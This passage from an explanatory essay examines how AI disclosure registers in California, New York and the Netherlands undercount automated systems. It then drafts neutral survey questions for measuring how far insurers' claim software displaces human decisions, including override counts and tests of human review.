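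The second round was still incomplete, according to the commentary in CalMatters. The commentary names two missing systems, one that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people and one that predicts risk among patients in the state's health insurance programme. The law does not provide for checking agencies' answers or penalising wrong ones.

### New York City: "substantially assist or replace"

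Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must commission an independent audit of the tool for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. An employer that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to $1,500 for each repeat violation, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision making. The city defined this phrase after two rounds of comments from employers, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups. A tool meets the definition if an employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

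Suppose an employer gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 40 per cent and a writing test 20 per cent. The score doesn't outweigh the interview, so the employer is exempt unless the score can overrule the other results. If the employer moves one percentage point from the interview to the software, it needs an audit every year, even though the software and the applicants are the same. An outsider can't see the weights, and an employer that has never written them down can describe them however it likes.

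*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in late 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for New York jobs, so the definition had affected the behaviour it was meant to reveal.

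The low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may use no such tool, may have decided its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the rules. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the labour market may differ.

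A state audit later found that the city was not resolving the uncertainty. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the right department. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison does not cover employers that had declared themselves exempt.

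Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city department told the auditors it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The department accepted most of their recommendations but declined to investigate why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Without those steps, the department would be unlikely to see widespread non-compliance even if it existed.

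In August 2026, City & State New York (2026) reported that the comptroller had found New York City still had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools, more than eight years after the city passed a law to survey them. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) now requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

### Why a neutral term can still produce an undercount

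The low counts in California and New York came from asking organisations to decide whether their own software crossed a threshold when they had something to lose by saying yes. None of the recorded disputes in either place is about the phrase "automated decision". In New York, the fine may be a smaller risk than publishing an unfavourable bias audit, which could give evidence to someone suing for discrimination. American employers commonly worry if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the most successful group's. *Null Compliance* collected audits containing 386 such ratios, and only nine were below that level. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market fell below it, and some said clients had paid for audits and then withheld them.

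California's agencies faced no fine, but any agency that answered yes had to explain to the legislature how it limited bias and error. The employment department had refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the fraud software, saying the information might help criminals. Some agencies may also have misunderstood the question or not known what their software did. Ignorance is unlikely to explain the corrections department's first answer, since state regulations require it to use COMPAS.

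There is no reason to expect an undercount to stay the same size from year to year. If it did, it would matter less, because the trend would still be right. Suppose 400 employers use ranking software and half consider themselves covered, so a register shows 200. If 500 use it the following year but only 30 per cent consider themselves covered, because their lawyers have studied the exemptions, the register shows 150, a fall of a quarter, even though use has risen by a quarter.

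A statistical office would have an advantage over these registers because it keeps individual answers confidential and uses them only for statistics, so an employer that reported a ranking tool would not have to undergo an audit as a result. Employers who believed that promise would have much less reason to read the definition narrowly, though the meaning of "assist" would remain unsettled.

### The Dutch algorithm register

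California and New York may have designed their disclosure rules badly. A public register with a standard description of each system could do better, and the Dutch government's register, which opened in 2022, is good evidence of that. It held 675 descriptions at the start of 2025. By 5 June 2026 it held 1,450, and 513 organisations had joined, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). California, with more than twice the population, has eight entries. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the Dutch register includes municipalities and lower-stakes systems. But the Dutch also interpret the threshold for inclusion more broadly. One entry under "impactful algorithms" describes a decision tree, built from fixed rules, that helps the health inspectorate prioritise new care providers. California's health care access agency, by contrast, cited the absence of machine learning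 as a reason to leave its portal out.

The Netherlands has no general legal duty to register, so such a duty cannot explain the Dutch numbers. In a September 2025 letter to parliament, the responsible state secretary said the time was not yet right for one (Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, 2025). Members of parliament had instead passed a series of motions demanding faster progress, and ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of that year. The register's dashboard also lists every municipality, so a resident of Maastricht can see that the city has joined but published nothing. In California's first round, by contrast, an agency that overlooked a system looked the same as one that had none.

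The number of entries in a register depends on how diligently each organisation fills in the forms. Asten, a municipality with fewer than 20,000 inhabitants, has 13 entries, while Eindhoven, with more than 200,000, has six. Asten is unlikely to have automated more than Eindhoven. Organisations also often mislabel AI systems as algorithms, the Dutch data protection authority found in March 2026, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). The mislabelling may be unintentional, but it matters because the EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems.

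The Dutch register can also be compared with an outside count. In 2024 the Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance, asked 70 central government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems in current or past use, and only 5 per cent of these, or about 22, were in the register, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024). Some of the rest did not have to be registered, and 167 were still experimental. The register has more than doubled in size since the start of 2025, and the state secretary has asked the government's internal auditors to check how complete it is.

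## Rewriting a disempowerment indicator in neutral terms

Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, whereas registers count systems. A statistical office could not put that phrase on a form, but could turn it into a usable question in six steps, although some of the steps discard part of what the researchers wanted to know.

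### Six drafts of one question

A campaigner's first draft might read:

> What share of your company's major decisions have people lost to AI?

"Lost" presupposes that people ought to have kept the decisions. A manager who was glad to stop sorting invoices can't answer without accepting that premise. Removing the word gives a question close to the researchers' own metric:

> In the past 12 months, what share of your company's major decisions did AI systems primarily make?

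Two managers at the same company could still read "major" and "primarily" differently. The third draft replaces both words with a practice that somebody could check in the company's records:

> In the past 12 months, did your company use software that recommended or decided whether to pay an insurance claim?

This step loses the most information. A board's decision to buy a rival is no longer counted, though it may matter more than a thousand claims. The office could add similar questions about hiring, lending and ordering stock, but strategic decisions are too rare and too varied to count this way. However, respondents no longer have to decide whether a set of fixed rules is "AI". "Recommended or decided" is also less open to interpretation than "assist", which organisations tend to read narrowly when answering yes would put them at a disadvantage.

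A yes could still mean almost anything, so the fourth draft describes the human role. American insurance regulators have written useful definitions for a questionnaire that twelve states have been piloting. The August 2026 draft, in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), a set of meeting papers from the regulators' national association, distinguishes three roles for a system. "Support" provides information without suggesting a decision, "augmentation" suggests an answer to the person deciding, and "automation" involves no human intervention. A general survey could put these into plain words and add a level for software that decides unless somebody steps in:

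> Of the claims your company decided in the past 12 months, roughly what percentage fell into each group? Please answer separately for claims paid and claims refused.
>
> A. Staff decided without software.
> B. Software supplied information but recommended no outcome.
> C. Software recommended an outcome and a person made the final decision.
> D. Software decided, but a person could change the outcome before it took effect.
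> E. Software decided and no person could change the outcome before it took effect.

The request for separate answers comes from a finding about recruitment. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, examined how more than 30 employers used automated hiring tools and reported on 31 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations*. Most of the employers believed their tools only supported decisions, but ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the report, concludes that in practice they were using the tools to make decisions automatically. In one case study, a manager looked properly at candidates the software had marked green but only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them, so the software in effect made the rejections. A single answer for the whole process would hide that difference.

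The fifth draft lets respondents report change in both directions:

> In the past 12 months, did your company move any type of claim decision from staff to software? Did it move any type from software to staff?

With only the first of these questions, an insurer that withdrew a fraud detector after complaints would have nowhere to report it. The sixth draft adds an introduction that states the purpose and the users:

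> This survey measures how companies divide decisions between staff and software. Insurance supervisors, insurers, trade unions and researchers will use the results. Some want to know whether people are losing influence over decisions, and others want to know whether software is improving the service. The figures alone are not enough to answer either question.

### An insurer whose answers don't change

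All the figures in this example are invented. An insurer decides 10,000 claims a year. Software recommends paying or refusing each claim, and an employee signs off the final decision. In year one, staff overturn 20 per cent of the recommendations, which is 2,000 claims. In year two they overturn 1 per cent, or 100.

The insurer truthfully puts all its claims in group C in both years and reports that it moved no decisions in either direction. A human still makes the final decision, but the employee changed the outcome in 1,900 fewer claims, and the survey does not record this fall.

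The survey could also show a change that hardly matters. Suppose 200 of a country's 1,000 insurers use AI for claims in year one, and another 200 buy a tool that summarises customers' letters in year two. Reported adoption would double from 20 to 40 per cent, although software would still recommend and decide outcomes for the same number of claims. The levels in the fourth draft would prevent this mistake, because the new tools belong in group B. The regulators' draft has a similar safeguard, since it counts all AI systems and, separately, the models that advise on or automate decisions about customers.

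Their draft would miss the fall in overturned claims, however, because it includes questions about whether there is a human in the loop and whether the company can modify the model, but not about how often staff overrule it. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, told the regulators that the most consistent answer he gets about governance is that a human is in the loop. He suggested that companies should be able to show an example in which a person challenged or changed a result. That is a better test, but the insurer would still pass it in year two, because the test requires only one example and staff overturned 100 claims that year.

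Companies can also have legal reasons to stress the human role. Two Black homeowners sued the American insurer State Farm, alleging that it scrutinised Black customers' claims more closely. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) recounts that State Farm admitted to using "almost two dozen" automated or rules-based tools to route claims and help identify possible fraud, but argued that employees ultimately handled each claim at their own discretion. If a court accepts this argument, the homeowners may have to sue individually rather than on behalf of a class of customers. The argument may be true, but a statistician should expect companies to defend it.

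Rules that require a human signature have the same weakness as questions that ask whether there was one. In a pilot that began in January 2026, private companies review requests for certain treatments under Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, and may use AI to do so. A human clinician must review every denial. Hanson reported in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, for Newsweek, that the companies' pay depends on requests that don't lead to a paid claim. By March the agency in charge had confronted four of the six companies about problems including questionable patterns of denials. It found those patterns by looking at outcomes, since checking that a clinician had reviewed each denial could not have revealed them.

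### How often people overrule software

There is no normal overturn rate to compare the insurer with, because rates vary widely by type of decision. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of prescription warnings from hospital software, depending on the study. Judges in the first randomised field trial of a risk assessment tool followed its recommendations 70 per cent of the time, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts. If an office pooled such different decisions, its figure would mostly reflect which industries had answered the survey. It would be safer to publish the trend for each type of decision separately.

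The rate also depends on what counts as overruling. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) followed 108 tickets at a security operations centre, where analysts investigate possible cyberattacks with the help of an AI system. The analysts kept some or all of the AI's draft text in 91 per cent of their closing reports, but agreed with its verdict in 67 per cent of cases and adopted its recommended action in 69 per cent. The overturn rate for the same tickets is therefore 9, 33 or 31 per cent. For insurance claims, the form would need to specify whether paying £900 instead of the recommended £1,000 counts as overruling.

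Agreement doesn't prove that the software influenced anybody, either. *Man and machine* describes a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In many of the other cases, they presumably agreed with it already. The insurer's staff may likewise have reached the same conclusion as the software on most claims before seeing its recommendation.

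A low overturn rate may also mean that the software has improved. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) offers a useful way to think about this, because it separates how often people follow correct advice from how often they follow wrong advice. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *h* the share of right recommendations that staff follow, and *f* the share of wrong ones that they follow. Then

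overturn rate = *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*).

The invented insurer's figures fit several quite different stories, if every claim has one right answer:

| Story | *p* | *h* | *f* | Overturned | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: staff catch every error | 80% | 100% | 0% | 2,000 | 0 |
| Year 1: staff overrule at random | 80% | 80% | 80% | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| Year 2: the software has improved | 99% | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
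| Year 2: staff have mostly stopped checking | 80% | 100% | 95% | 100 | 1,900 |

Research on American bail decisions makes the random story more plausible. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, according to the working-paper version. If the insurer's staff had been like most of these judges, customers would have been better off when the staff stopped intervening, but the staff would still have lost influence. An indicator of influence should record that loss without implying that the decisions got worse.

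Other studies also make it plausible that staff stop checking. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists read 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI missed a finding. In those cases, radiologists without AI had 32 per cent higher sensitivity, meaning that they detected more of the cancers present. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which experts were more likely to accept a wrongly harsh decision if they believed it came from an AI rather than a person, which is worrying for an insurer whose software recommends refusals.

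*Man and machine* finds no sign of over-reliance among judges, and in one American state the influence of the recommendations declined over time. But the good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States, so nobody can infer from them whether a particular insurer's staff still read the files.

### Adding back what the rewriting lost

Three more questions would recover much of the lost information. The first is a count:

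> In how many claims did the final decision differ from the software's recommendation to pay or refuse?

The insurer would report 2,000 and then 100. The wording is neutral, but the figures may be hard to obtain. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), which proposes ways to measure companies' use of AI from their system data, explains that identifying an override means linking a person's action to the software's earlier output, and that many systems don't record the link. It also warns about "rubber-stamping", where more work is completed automatically while people review less of it. This would look like a success in ordinary usage data.

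Some companies should already have the records. In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let a designated person override their output, as the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) notes. That requirement alone doesn't show how often people override the output.

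The second question concerns control of the rules:

> Who can change the rules or thresholds that the software applies to claims: claims staff, other staff at your company, only the supplier, or nobody?

This could change how a user interprets the fall to 100. Claims staff may have noticed in year one that the software was refusing valid claims for storm damage, and had the rule changed. They would then overturn fewer cases because they had already influenced the decisions through the rule. If only the supplier can change the rules, that explanation is much less likely. The ICO would not accept control of the rules as a substitute for reviewing individual cases. It argues that people configure a hiring tool long before any real decision and can't alter a specific outcome by doing so. A statistical office doesn't have to settle this, because it can publish the two figures side by side.

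The third question is whether the company could manage without the system. If the form asks this directly, nearly every manager will say yes, and nobody can check. It is better to ask about something that happened:

> In the past 12 months, did your company decide claims for at least one full working day without the software, as a test or because of a fault? If so, how many claims did it decide per day without the software, compared with a normal day?

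An insurer that normally decides 40 claims a day and managed 35 without the software has kept most of its ability to do the work. An insurer that managed only three has lost most of that ability, and one that has never tried doesn't know how much it has kept. The ICO's toolkit suggests that organisations keep the option of switching to a manual process, so it wouldn't be unusual to ask them how many decisions they can make without the software. The statistical office should publish the numbers without a label such as "dangerously dependent", because choosing a cut-off for the label would reintroduce the contested judgement.

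None of these questions can show whether the software improved or the staff became less careful. To find out, the insurer would need a blind comparison, in which experienced staff decide a random sample of 200 claims without seeing the recommendations. If they disagreed with the software on about 40, as we would expect from the year-one rate, the low overturn rate in year two would suggest that staff had stopped checking. If they disagreed on about two, the software had probably improved. This would be too expensive for a general survey but feasible for a regulator or a small panel of volunteers. As another check, the ICO suggests that the organisation deliberately give reviewers misleading information to see whether they notice.

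Adding a question about whether human review was *meaningful* would require survey respondents to judge their own staff. British law uses the same word, treating a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The ICO, a regulator that can investigate company by company, asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. The ICO (2026) itself cites evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that guidance limited to decisions without meaningful human involvement covers an "extremely narrow" area. A statistical office could instead ask for facts that bear on the judgement, such as how many claims each reviewer signs off in a day and whether the reviewer can overturn a recommendation without a supervisor's approval.

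Asking whether the person *should* have made the decision, or whether an overturned claim was *important*, would also revive the dispute, as would combining the answers into an "index of disempowerment". Describing a 95 per cent fall in the number of overturned claims as a rise in disempowerment is a mixed claim, in Alexandrova's sense, because it depends on a view about how much influence people ought to have.

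### Translation or disguise

A serious objection to the rewriting is that it could dishonestly hide the indicator's purpose. Suppose a campaign group writes to its donors that it is building a disempowerment index, but writes to a statistical office that it wants neutral data on software in business. The office runs the survey, and a year later a newspaper prints both letters. Insurers who filled in the form would feel deceived, and a minister who disliked the results would have a good excuse to dismiss them. People who learn that one survey had a hidden purpose may also doubt the office's other statistics. The neutral wording would then have done more harm than an openly loaded question, which would at least have made the purpose clear to everyone.

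Rewriting a disempowerment indicator in neutral terms can disguise its purpose, so the proposer should publish that purpose and describe it in the same way to everyone. Researchers who worry about gradual disempowerment can say so in their proposal, and the statistical office can publish the proposal along with its reasons for accepting it. A motive doesn't bias a count by itself. For example, road safety campaigners and car makers both want to know the number of road deaths, though for different reasons.

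The other condition is that sceptics would accept the same figure. An office can test this before it collects data by asking a campaigner and a software supplier what result would count against their views. The supplier might concede that its product had not improved if blind reviewers still disagreed with it on a fifth of claims, and the campaigner might concede that staff had not stopped checking if the reviewers disagreed with it on only one in a hundred. If the campaigner replies that every result would confirm disempowerment, the proposal is advocacy, even if its wording is neutral.

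The reply is convincing, but managers who read that some users are worried about lost influence may report more human control than there is. The office could measure this effect by giving half of a pilot sample the full introduction and the other half a shorter one with a link to the published purpose. If the answers differed noticeably, the office should still publish the purpose, but it would need to rely more on logs and less on managers' estimates.

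### A short test for a proposed indicator

An agency could put five questions to anyone who proposes an indicator of this kind:

1. If two people who disagree about AI fill in the form from the same company's records, do they give the same answers?
2. Can respondents report a change in either direction?
3. If the agency invents a company where people's influence clearly falls, does at least one published figure change? If it invents one where nothing important happens, do the headline figures stay still?
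4. Can the proposer name users with opposing views and a decision that each would make with the figures?
5. Has the proposer published the purpose, and does the proposer describe it the same way to supporters and to the agency?

The researchers' original metric fails the first question because it uses the words "major" and "primarily". The sixth draft does well on the first two questions but fails the third, because the insurer's answers stay the same when the number of overturned claims falls from 2,000 to 100. Adding that number to the indicator fixes the problem. The indicator also needs users, and better wording won't supply them. An insurance supervisor could use the counts to choose which companies to inspect, and an insurer could use them to decide whether its reviewers have too many files. A proposer should get both to confirm in writing that they would use the counts before approaching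 a statistical office.
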